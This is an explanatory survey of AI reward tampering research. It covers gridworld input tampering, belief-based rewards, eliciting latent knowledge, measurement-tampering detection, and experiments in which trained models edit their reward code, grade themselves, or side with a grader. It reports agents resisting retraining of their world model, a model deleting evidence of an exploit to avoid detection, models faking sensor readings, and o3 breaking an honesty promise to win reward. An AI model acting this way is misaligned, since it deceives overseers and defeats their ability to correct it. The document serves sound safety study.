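In the second version of the grid, the agent can tamper with the reward program's input but not with the program itself. The agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it, and the program counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The grid has one real diamond. A special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent steps on it. The fakes move with the agent, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth, they all disappear. It gets the most reward by adding four fakes and walking to the goal area, where it appears to have delivered four diamonds.

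This is input tampering, because the agent leaves the reward program alone and falsifies its input. Scoring the future by the present reward program doesn't help, since that program also counts four diamonds in the faked view. The agent could in principle score future states by how they would look through today's untouched camera, but the designers would then have to supply a function from every state of the world to the image that camera would produce. The reward program is much easier to supply because it is usually already running on a nearby computer.

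According to Claim 6 of the revised paper, a standard reward maximizer may tamper with its input. The agent has less reason to do so when it shares one camera with the reward program, because covering the lens also blinds the agent. A robot with one camera for steering and another for scoring could tape pictures over the scoring camera without losing the view it steers by.

According to Claim 7, whenever a fixed policy reliably does the task, some reward function over the whole history avoids the problem. This function gives reward only as long as the agent follows that policy. In the grid, it would reward an agent that takes one step up and one to the right and then stops. Dewey had used the same construction to show that his class of agents contains every possible agent. The construction has little practical use, because designers who know the right policy could program the agent to follow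 it.

### Rewards computed from beliefs

The revised paper's other remedy, belief-based reward, comes from Hibbard. The agent's world model, which the paper calls a predictive model, summarizes past actions and observations in a belief state, a list of numbers that it uses to predict what comes next. The reward program reads this list instead of the camera image. At step *t*, the agent maximizes the expected value of

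$$\sum_{i>t}R\bigl(B_i^{\,t};\,\Theta^R\bigr)$$

Here Θ^R is the reward program's settings, and *Bᵢᵗ* is the belief state that the agent's present model would reach at step *i*, given the actions and observations it predicts. If the agent considers adding four fake diamonds, the predicted belief state still has one real diamond on the grid, because the present model accounts for how the fakes got there.

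The superscript *t* means that the agent judges its plans by its present model, so it has no reason to deceive its future self. If it judged them by what its future self would believe, it could do well by damaging its memory or its model until it believed that every diamond was in place. The 2019 version of the paper compares this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would let people believe that their lives were perfect.

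Belief-based rewards can also encourage the agent to look at the goal area. Suppose the reward is 1 when the belief state shows at least 90 percent confidence that a diamond is there, and 0 otherwise. An agent that starts at 50 percent gets nothing if it doesn't look and an average of 0.5 if it does. Everitt and his co-authors make the general point that a reward function need only give a reward when the task has clearly been completed. If the reward instead equals the probability that a diamond is there, looking doesn't raise the expected reward.

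### The incentive to freeze the world model

Hibbard had noticed that an agent whose utility depends on its model may resist improvements to the model. The revised paper shows that this can happen even when only the format in which the model represents beliefs changes. In its example, the world has two possible states, and one model represents 90 percent confidence in the first state as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9).

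Suppose the first state is "the diamond is in the goal area", and the reward program returns the model's first number. With the original model, a delivered diamond gives a reward of 0.9. If retraining happens to reverse the order of the numbers, the same diamond gives 0.1, and the agent gets 0.9 when it is 90 percent sure the diamond is somewhere else. The retrained agent will therefore push diamonds out of the goal area, even though the reward program has not changed and the agent's beliefs may be as accurate as before.

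An agent that accounts for future changes predicts this. Retraining will ruin its later work, as judged by its present model and reward program, so it has a reason to keep its model as it is. According to Claim 8, such an agent may have an instrumental goal (one it pursues as a means to reward) of preserving its predictive model. It would have the same reason to block a retraining that also made its predictions more accurate. If it could change the reward program too, it might instead accept the new model and make the program read the second number.

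Claim 9 concerns an agent that plans as if its present model will produce all its later beliefs. No causal path then runs from its actions through a future model to its reward, so it has no reason to influence its future models, and engineers can retrain it without resistance. However, the agent also won't object to a retraining that reverses the numbers, and it will push diamonds out of the goal area afterwards. The engineers therefore have to check that the reward program still reads the beliefs correctly each time they retrain the model.

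### When the remedy works

Claim 9 assumes that the reward program is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning the model and its belief states affect the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose engineers display the belief state on a screen and switch the agent off whenever the first number in it falls below 0.5. The agent's beliefs then affect what happens to it, so it may gain by changing how its model encodes them.

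Even when both assumptions hold, Claim 9 shows only that the agent has no reason to interfere with its model. To prevent input tampering, the reward program must also interpret the belief states correctly. Otherwise, the agent can earn reward by getting into states that the program misinterprets, a practical problem that later researchers have faced. The revised paper argues that correct interpretation is possible in principle if the agent leaves its model alone, because each belief state then keeps the same meaning.

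The beliefs must also contain the relevant information. A belief state summarizes past actions and observations, so it can't reveal progress on a task if those actions and observations don't. If engineers train the model only to predict observations, training won't teach it to track real diamonds unless they might show up in some future observation. In the grid they might, because the agent starts with a clear view and can clear it again by trying to add a fifth fake. Hibbard's agent needed to switch its delusion box off for the same reason. If the agent could never remove the fakes, a model that didn't track the real diamond might predict its observations just as well.

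The argument for belief-based rewards is more general than Hibbard's examples, and its assumptions are easier to check, but it is still an argument about a diagram. The gridworld experiment with a trained agent tested the remedy for reward function tampering. The revised paper left for later experiments the question of whether belief-based rewards are easier to design than rewards based on the whole history.

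### What the diagrams leave out

A causal diagram can show that an agent might benefit from tampering, but not by how much. In the earlier numerical example, the agent seized its reward channel when it had 1,000 steps left but kept working when it had 200, and the diagram would be the same in both cases. The person drawing the diagram also has to know which variables affect which, and a missing arrow can hide a causal path.

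The absence of a path doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave something alone either. A robot with no reason to interfere with a sensor might still drive over the sensor's cable on its way to the goal area. The path rule covers only what the agent would affect as a means to reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave side effects for later work.

Their argument about self-deception also treats the planner and the world model as one agent. But the planner may choose actions that score well only because the model is wrong, as with the robot whose model predicted that putting on its lens cap would clean the floor. The 2019 paper acknowledges this but expects it to be less dangerous than other kinds of tampering, because the agent will usually become ineffective. That seems reasonable when the plan fails outright, but less so when the model correctly predicts how to gain control of a building and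 is wrong only about whether the people inside will be better off.

The largest problem these analyses leave out is a badly chosen goal. Everitt and Hutter separate tampering from reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function without changing the function or its input. They cite an agent trained on the video game *Road Runner* that preferred to get killed at the end of the first level rather than move on to the harder second level. It did this without changing the program that kept the score. The care machine that operates on Tom to make him happy wouldn't need to tamper with its reward program, its cameras or its world model either.

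## Locating what is valued inside a learned model, 2011 to 2026

A belief-based reward works only if the reward program reads the agent's world model correctly. If designers wrote the model, they would know which variable stood for a diamond or a person's health. A learned model is now usually a neural network, and its internal state at any moment is a list of thousands of unlabeled numbers, called activations. Designers have to describe what they value before training produces the network. Hibbard left open how the agent would then find anything as complicated as a person's health in it.

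### Carrying a goal into a new model

Even a goal that refers to the right variable can lose its meaning when the agent learns more. For example, designers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, so the utility function would no longer refer to anything in the model. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment, including the states and objects it contains.

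An agent that values only its own inputs never has such a crisis, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejected this solution because the agent may manipulate its reward signal.

He proposed translating the utility function instead. Let *U*₀ be the utility function for the old model. A map φ gives, for each state *s* of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state *s*′ of the old one. The new utility function is then

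$$U_1(s)\;=\;\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

To find φ, de Blanc also constructed a map in the other direction and required that each model be usable in place of the other. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back, the answer should be as close as possible to the new model's own prediction. The translated state should also lead to the same sensor readings as the original.

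His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps, improved them by small changes, and kept the best result of ten runs:

| Cell in the five-cell model | Corresponding cell in the four-cell model |
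|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect. The map is less accurate in the middle. It gives an agent that steps right from cell 3 about an even chance of arriving at the right end, which is really two steps away. This doesn't affect the goal here because the agent can see when it is at the end. If the goal had been to stand in cell 2 of the old corridor, the new utility would be 1 in cell 2 and about 0.5 in cell 3, and it is hard to say whether that is right.

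De Blanc called his method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also needs an old model that people understand well enough to write *U*₀. A neural network that learns everything from data may never have had such a model.

### Pointing at what people value

In 2017 Abram Demski divided wireheading into an easy and a hard problem. The easy problem, which Dewey's observation-utility maximizer already solves, is to stop an agent from tampering with a utility function that its designers know how to compute. The hard problem arises when designers can't supply the function. If they want the agent to satisfy a person, they need what Demski called a stable pointer to that person's values, so that the agent has no incentive to make the person easier to satisfy.

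Demski later split the delusion box problem in the same way. Model-based utility functions solve the easy part, in which the agent can use its model to recognize the delusion. The hard part is to guarantee that an agent with an imperfect model will also avoid the delusions it fails to recognize.

The easy problem can turn into the hard one if the utility function is too difficult to compute. Demski imagined an AI built to do whatever an ideal society would decide after long deliberation. The AI can't simulate that society, so it has to reason about what the society would decide. Suppose it concludes that the society would build an exact copy of it. The copy would make the same choices as the AI, so the AI could settle on a policy under which the copy takes over the deliberations and makes the society's values easy to satisfy. Demski tentatively suggested that the AI should ignore any influence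 its choices have on its estimate of its own utility function.

John Wentworth explained in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) why a pointer to human values is hard to construct. People mostly value things they infer rather than observe directly, such as the happiness of someone they will never meet. Statisticians call such quantities latent variables. These variables belong to a person's model of the world and may have no counterpart in an AI's model, or in the world itself. For example, a person may sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but ghosts don't exist, so it isn't clear what an AI should do about that wish.

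Suppose an AI tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank those worlds. In some of the worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice the genocide when the pictures contain no sign of it. The AI may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't help much, because they would have to predict all the consequences of each action. Some actions may not even fit into the person's model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern thinker's.

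Wentworth concluded that the AI will often predict the world wrongly if it plans with the person's model, but if it plans with its own model, the variables that the person's values depend on may be undefined.

### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this into a training problem. They asked how to train a model to report facts that it has learned but that don't appear in its visible output.

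"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. A neural network, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve. Some of the best-looking plans may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video accurately in such a case, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. If people could find out from the predictor whether the diamond would still be there, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

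The obvious approach is to train a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions. People can label examples only when they are sure what happened, so the training set contains simple robberies and clumsy tampering. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on it:

$$\text{direct translator: }\;T(z)\qquad\qquad\text{human simulator: }\;H(v,a)$$

Here *z* is the predictor's internal state, *v* is the video it predicts, and *a* is the planned actions. The direct translator uses *z* to work out where the diamond is. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, and the training set contains only those cases.

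Labeling errors make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 examples and get 50 wrong because a convincing fake fooled them. The direct translator disagrees with those 50 labels, while the human simulator matches all 10,000, so training favors the human simulator.

The difference matters once a planner uses the reporter's answers as its goal. Suppose one plan locks the vault and has a 95 percent chance of keeping the diamond safe. Another lets a thief take the diamond but covers the camera lens with a photograph that has a 99 percent chance of convincing a viewer the diamond is safe. The direct translator scores the plans at 0.95 and 0, so the planner locks the vault. The human simulator scores them at about 0.95 and 0.99, so the planner chooses the photograph. The designers wanted a goal about the diamond, and the predictor represents the theft, but the human simulator's score depends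 on what the camera shows. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box for the same reason.

### Looking for a way to favor the translator

Christiano and colleagues tested possible solutions with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it could still produce a bad reporter. The situation can be unlikely, because they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case.

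One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer gets these examples wrong, but one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of gets them right. That second reporter will still miss a trick that depends on physics no person understands.

Another approach is to penalize complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours. However, the size of the human model is fixed, and the dictionary may grow with the predictor. If the human model takes a million bits and the dictionary takes 10,000, the penalty favors the translator. If a much larger predictor needs a dictionary of five million bits, the penalty favors the simulator.

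A third proposal uses the order in which the predictor computes its results. The predictor should establish that a robber takes the diamond before it establishes what the video will show, so designers could penalize reporters that wait for the later result. The breaker responds with a robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be is still undetermined. A reporter can avoid the penalty by answering "safe" at that point.

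The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for better ideas. One entry proposed rewarding reporters whose answers respond strongly to changes in the predictor's state. *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the predictor's state only as a source of random numbers, for picking among the situations a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers vary a great deal but are no more honest.

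The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* tries to avoid translation. Normally the predictor expects to see a diamond because the diamond stays in the vault. If it reaches the same prediction by a different internal route, something may have happened to the camera. Designers could then reject the plan without knowing which activations stand for the diamond, but they would have to decide how unusual a route must be to justify rejecting it.

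### Two experiments with known answers

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a small version of the vault in code. A list in the program contains a "Diamond" object, and a protector and a robber each carry out several actions on it. Three measurements then check the contents for a diamond's shine, a diamond's hardness and the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks to return positive results. All three measurements are therefore positive even though the diamond is gone.

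They trained a language model on 5,000 trusted examples, where the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which were undetected fakes like this. The model learned to predict the measurements well. They then tried to extract from its activations whether the diamond was really there, without using the true answers for the untrusted examples. They scored each method by AUROC, which here is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen real diamond above a randomly chosen fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

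One of the better methods looks for signs of failed tampering. If one check finds a diamond and another doesn't, somebody has probably interfered. The method trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognize such cases, in the hope that it will also react when every check has been fooled. On the vault, this method and three others beat the simple baselines. (The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers.)

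The results were worse on more realistic material. In one dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories in which an AI with a profit target sometimes forged its bank records to fool an auditor. The probe for tampering did best but was far from perfect, and some probes trained only on the trusted stories rated fakes above real successes. In a task that involved telling correct programs from wrong ones that happened to pass their tests, no method came close to the probe with the true answers. The researchers had written or generated the tampering, so the experiment did not test the detector against a model acting to evade it.

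Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. They used eight base models and twelve tasks, which gave them 96 "quirky" models.

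The researchers trained probes only on Alice's questions, where the correct answer and the model's own answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to predict either one. On Bob's questions, where the two differ, the probes mostly followed the correct answer. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75 percent, for an average AUROC of just under 0.8. A separate detector that looked for unusual patterns in the probes' outputs distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

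This is evidence that a reader trained on easy, honest cases can also work on harder, dishonest ones, but it is a mild test of ARC's worry. Bob's mistakes follow a simple rule, and the name in the prompt indicates when to expect them, whereas a human simulator copies the judgment of a person fooled by the evidence. The results also depended heavily on the method. One that searched for consistent answers without using labels recovered only 15 percent of the gap when trained on both Alice's and Bob's questions.

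### Reading models in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments trained models to hide specific information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by clever questioning and by examining the model's activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that outside auditors generally can't see a model's activations before its release. They therefore usually have to rely on questioning.

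The most ambitious recent tool is the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary English. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer *V* turns an activation *x* into a short description, and the reconstructor *R* tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error

$$\lVert x-R(V(x))\rVert^2$$

This method mostly avoids the labels that cause trouble in ARC's example, because people never have to judge whether a description is true. It still relies on some outside judgment, since training was unstable until both models were first trained on summaries that Claude had written of the preceding text, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

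Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's activations contain knowledge that the model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. They phrased each question in 32 ways, and for almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone, so the test would reveal much less about it.

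In another test, the researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks that were missing necessary information, and kept the cases where it made up an answer without admitting it. Some of the descriptions referred to "mock license records" or a fake audit. When Qwen hadn't invented anything, the test raised a false alarm about 1 percent of the time. But the detection rate varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare designs.

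Anthropic uses these tools to audit its models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed the evidence of an exploit it had written, the descriptions presented the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection.

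The descriptions also contain many false claims, and longer training doesn't reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing found that every test score improved during the first 100 rounds. In the next 400, the scores for identifying a book's period and for describing how the model had solved a math problem fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. A description that repeats the original text can help rebuild the activation without telling an auditor anything new.

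The researchers reduced false claims by adding a judge, another language model that rewards claims it can verify. But the judge can check only a description's claims about the text or its likely continuation. The researchers instructed it to ignore claims about the model's inner state because it cannot check them, though auditors often need those claims most. ARC's reporter had the same gap in its training data. Using the judge throughout training also made descriptions vague, so the researchers used it only for a short final phase.

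### Whether human-like concepts are enough

An optimistic reply to most of this is that a capable model should learn concepts close to ours, because trees, diamonds and people are real patterns that help anyone predict the world. Wentworth thought that even an alien with a very different model could recognize what we call a tree. A language model has also read billions of sentences about diamonds. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work showing that language models represent truth and falsehood linearly, and the quirky models are further evidence for this view. If this view is right, designers don't need to build a concept of the diamond's safety, because training will supply one.

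They still have to select it, because a model that understands people well will also have a concept of what a person would believe about the diamond, and better models should represent both better. So the reply makes ARC's direct translator more plausible without ruling out the human simulator.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when several concepts compete. They gave Llama models pairs of solutions to math problems, one right and one wrong, and tried various methods for getting the models' judgment of which was right. Some methods learn from easy labeled questions and others use no labels. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution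 usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than 2.

They also used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was true, almost every method produced answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports a simpler failure from a 2025 experiment, in which a method that uses no labels did no better than guessing when picking the better of two poems. The experiment defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, but did not tell the model.

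The math result is the most informative of these. The same methods were more accurate on the unaltered problems, so the models represented which solution was correct, but somebody's opinion still shifted the readings away from it. The Llama models are small and old by 2026 standards, and newer models might represent correctness more strongly. But Canavan and colleagues point out that people would most want these methods for questions they can't answer themselves, where they would have no correct answers to check the methods against.

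Reading a model's knowledge now works well enough to give auditors useful leads. Using the reading as an agent's goal is much more demanding, and none of these experiments tried it. Suppose a reading method has a 5 percent chance of missing the tampering in any plan that tampers with the camera, independently for each plan. An auditor who checks one such plan will usually get a correct warning. If a planner considers 100 of them, the chance that the method misses at least one is over 99 percent, and a planner that maximizes the reading will search for a plan the method misses.

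## Whether trained systems take control of their reward: experiments from 2017 to 2026

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent uses the delusion box because they defined the agent to maximize reward. Engineers who train a neural network with reward don't define it that way. They let the network act, and after each reward an algorithm adjusts it to make it more likely to repeat what it just did. Only experiments can show whether the trained network pursues reward, the task, or something else that went along with reward during training.

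### Turner's objection

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a trained network but does not generally become its goal. His argument concerned policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behavior directly and don't use a model of the environment. In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, and those are mostly about trash. Later the AI may learn what the button does, but by then it values putting trash away. If it pressed the button, it would train itself to press buttons and would put away less trash, so it leaves the button alone, much as Dewey's cleaning robot left its utility function alone.

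Turner also rejected two quick arguments that trained systems will seek reward. The first is that training selects for networks that collect a lot of reward, so it must produce networks that seek reward. But if an AI gets reward only for reaching a red exit, training selects just as strongly for reaching exits and for reaching red things. The second relies on theorems showing that a learning algorithm eventually finds the policy with the most reward. Those theorems hold only if the agent tries everything, and a sensible agent avoids some experiments for the same reason that a sensible person avoids some drugs. Turner agreed that AIXI would seize its reward, but doubted that trained systems become more like AIXI as they become more capable.

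*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the usual reply, which concerns agents that plan. It argues that a simple agent may only associate high reward with satisfying people, but that an agent with a good world model can reason about the consequences of its actions and discover that tampering would bring more reward. The paper assumes that a trained agent keeps trying to maximize the reward it anticipates, which Turner disputes. Other critics have pointed out that a simple training method may produce a network that has learned to plan internally, and that its plans could aim at reward. That is possible, but the network could also learn to plan for another goal, such as clean streets.

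In 2022, Turner assumed that an agent early in its training has no thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen. But language models have already read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. In 2025 he wrote that this made reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, although he still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously.

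The two views are hard to tell apart because a model in training usually gets the reward by doing the task. Even obvious cheating doesn't show which is right, since a model that writes the expected test results into its program instead of solving the problem may only be trying to pass the tests. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using "reward" loosely, repeating what it has read about AI, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

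Turner proposed a stricter test, in which the system must choose between getting reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without getting reward. He would count his prediction as wrong if an ordinarily trained system chose the reward more than 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal.

### Tomatoes, blocks and a reward program

The early experiments show mainly that tampering can happen. In 2017 DeepMind released a set of small grid games for research on AI safety. In one, an agent waters tomatoes that dry out at random, but if it steps into a bucket, everything looks to it like a watered tomato. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) reused the game in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* and found that a standard learning algorithm still settles for the bucket. DeepMind's REALab (2020)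 sent the feedback itself through simulated objects that the agent could interfere with.

In 2024 Carson Denison and co-authors, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, then gave it access to the program that computed its reward. The model edited the program in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. Turner took the low rate as support for his view. The experiment also gives his critics some support, because it shows that a model trained on easier forms of gaming can go on to tamper with its reward without having practiced tampering.

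### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave the model direct control of the number. They first proved a simple result about an agent whose reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one action, *w*, always produces a reward of 1, while no honest action *a* can expect more than some lower figure *r*. Then, whatever the discount rate, the total values of the two actions satisfy

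$$Q(w)-Q(a)\;\ge\;1-r\;>\;0$$

If honest work earns at most 0.6, for example, choosing it once costs the agent at least 0.4.

To test this, Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in runs of 500 rounds. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, or summarized news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was its reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from whether the grade determined the reward.

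When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside scoring, both were around 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, inflation reached about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect, so much of it was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, where right and wrong answers are clearer, inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade set the reward.

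An important difference from the theorem is that the model in the experiment writes an answer and then a grade, so it can write its best summary and still give itself a 1. It would get the same reward for nonsense with a grade of 1. Self-grading therefore removes the incentive to do the task well but doesn't penalize doing it well. Accordingly, Mistral kept an arithmetic accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades, whereas Llama mostly abandoned the tasks.

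This is wireheading, but it isn't evidence against Turner. Training reinforced whatever the models wrote before a high reward, which always included a high grade. A model could learn to inflate the grade this way without representing reward at all. To find out what it was pursuing, researchers would have to change the grade's effect after training and see whether the model stopped inflating it.

### A button that resets every need

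*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studied a case where tampering can yield only a limited amount of reward. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The reward for success is at most 1, and slightly less for slower solutions. The agent also has three needs, represented as numbers that grow over time: to see new views, to pick something up and to open something. It gets extra reward for relieving them.

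Each need *hₖ* runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. The agent's total drive *D* is the sum of their squares, and its extra reward at each step is the fall in *D*:

$$D(h)=\sum_{k=1}^{3}h_k^2,\qquad r_t=D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1})$$

Over an episode of *T* steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t\;=\;D(h_0)-D(h_T)\;\le\;0.75$$

The agent can't collect more relief than the 0.75 of drive it started with. If it relieves a need that has grown back, it only recovers the reward it lost while the need was growing. Discounting doesn't raise the limit.

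Metoyer then added a button that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start gives an immediate reward of 0.75, but later presses give very little. At the slower of two growth rates, each need rises by 1/160 per step, so waiting seven steps and pressing again gives a reward of less than 0.006.

An episode in which the agent fails the task therefore can't be worth more than 0.75, however often the agent presses the button. For comparison, Metoyer calculated the return from completing the task on 200 layouts of the grid. With the button available, every layout had a successful route worth at least 1.462. The best routes Metoyer found used the button once or twice and then completed the task.

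The trained agents did much worse. Metoyer used PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, with two growth rates and with a common way of rescaling the learning signal turned on or off, and ran each of the four settings twenty times. 71 of the 80 runs learned the task without the button, but only 2 did with it. In a second task, 20 of 20 runs learned without the button and 0 of 20 with it.

Those failed agents chose among their seven actions almost at random rather than constantly pressing the button, and in two of the four settings they pressed it less often than chance. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent of episodes. When Metoyer replayed the final agents on the same 200 layouts, their typical total return was between 0.69 and 0.73, less than half of what was available.

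An agent that uses Ring and Orseau's delusion box gets more reward than it could without the box, whereas Metoyer's agents got less reward than they could have by doing the task. A better planner would be more likely to exploit the delusion box, but in DoorKey it would press the button once or twice and then fetch the key. The result therefore shows that a learning algorithm can abandon a task even when a causal analysis finds no advantage in doing so, but it doesn't confirm the argument about ideal reward maximizers.

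Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the button about once every seven steps, which keeps its needs low and already earns it most of the 0.75. Almost all the runs reached the goal by chance early in training, but the reward for doing so was rare and competed with frequent small rewards for relief. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn how to reach it before losing the ability.

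The extra reward wasn't harmful without the button. At the slower growth rate, with rescaling on, all twenty runs learned the task when they received the extra reward and could not reset their needs. Eleven learned it from the task reward alone, and one learned it when the button was present. Charging the agent for each press repaired the damage:

| Cost per press | Runs that learned the task, out of 20 | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
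|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |

In a simplified grid, Metoyer calculated that an ideal agent would stop pressing once the cost exceeded 0.0114. The trained agents recovered at a cost somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. Metoyer had wrongly predicted that they would keep pressing at 0.1, and 9 of the project's 23 hypotheses were wrong. The study used essentially one configuration of PPO and didn't vary the setting that controls how random the agent's actions are, which could matter a great deal.

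### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI ran the experiment that comes closest to testing Turner's view against his critics', reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from the grader, the automatic process that scores its work.

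The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, because a model simply told what the grader rewards might recognize the test and behave accordingly. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded one programming style and users preferred another, and the second version swapped these preferences. Both versions described only what people and graders preferred, never how an AI behaved, so the model had no example to copy.

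The documents had to describe both sides' preferences because, when they described only one authority's preference in preliminary experiments, models inferred that the others agreed. A model with the goal of pleasing users might then adopt the grader's style because it had inferred that users liked it too.

If *f* is a programming style, the researchers compared how often the model used it in the two versions:

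$$\Delta_f=\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader prefers }f)-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{other side prefers }f)$$

*R* is the rate at which the model uses the style, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers checked the method on models they deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the correct one each time.

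They then applied it to intermediate versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. These versions came from a training run meant to improve capability, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users and leadership as the run went on. When the conflict was between two other authorities, the models' preference changed comparatively little.

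The clearest result comes from a task in which the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can finish only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. It broke it 9 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finished tasks. An early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. The odds of a broken promise were therefore about 68 times higher in the first condition than in the second for the late version, but only about 2 times higher for the early one.

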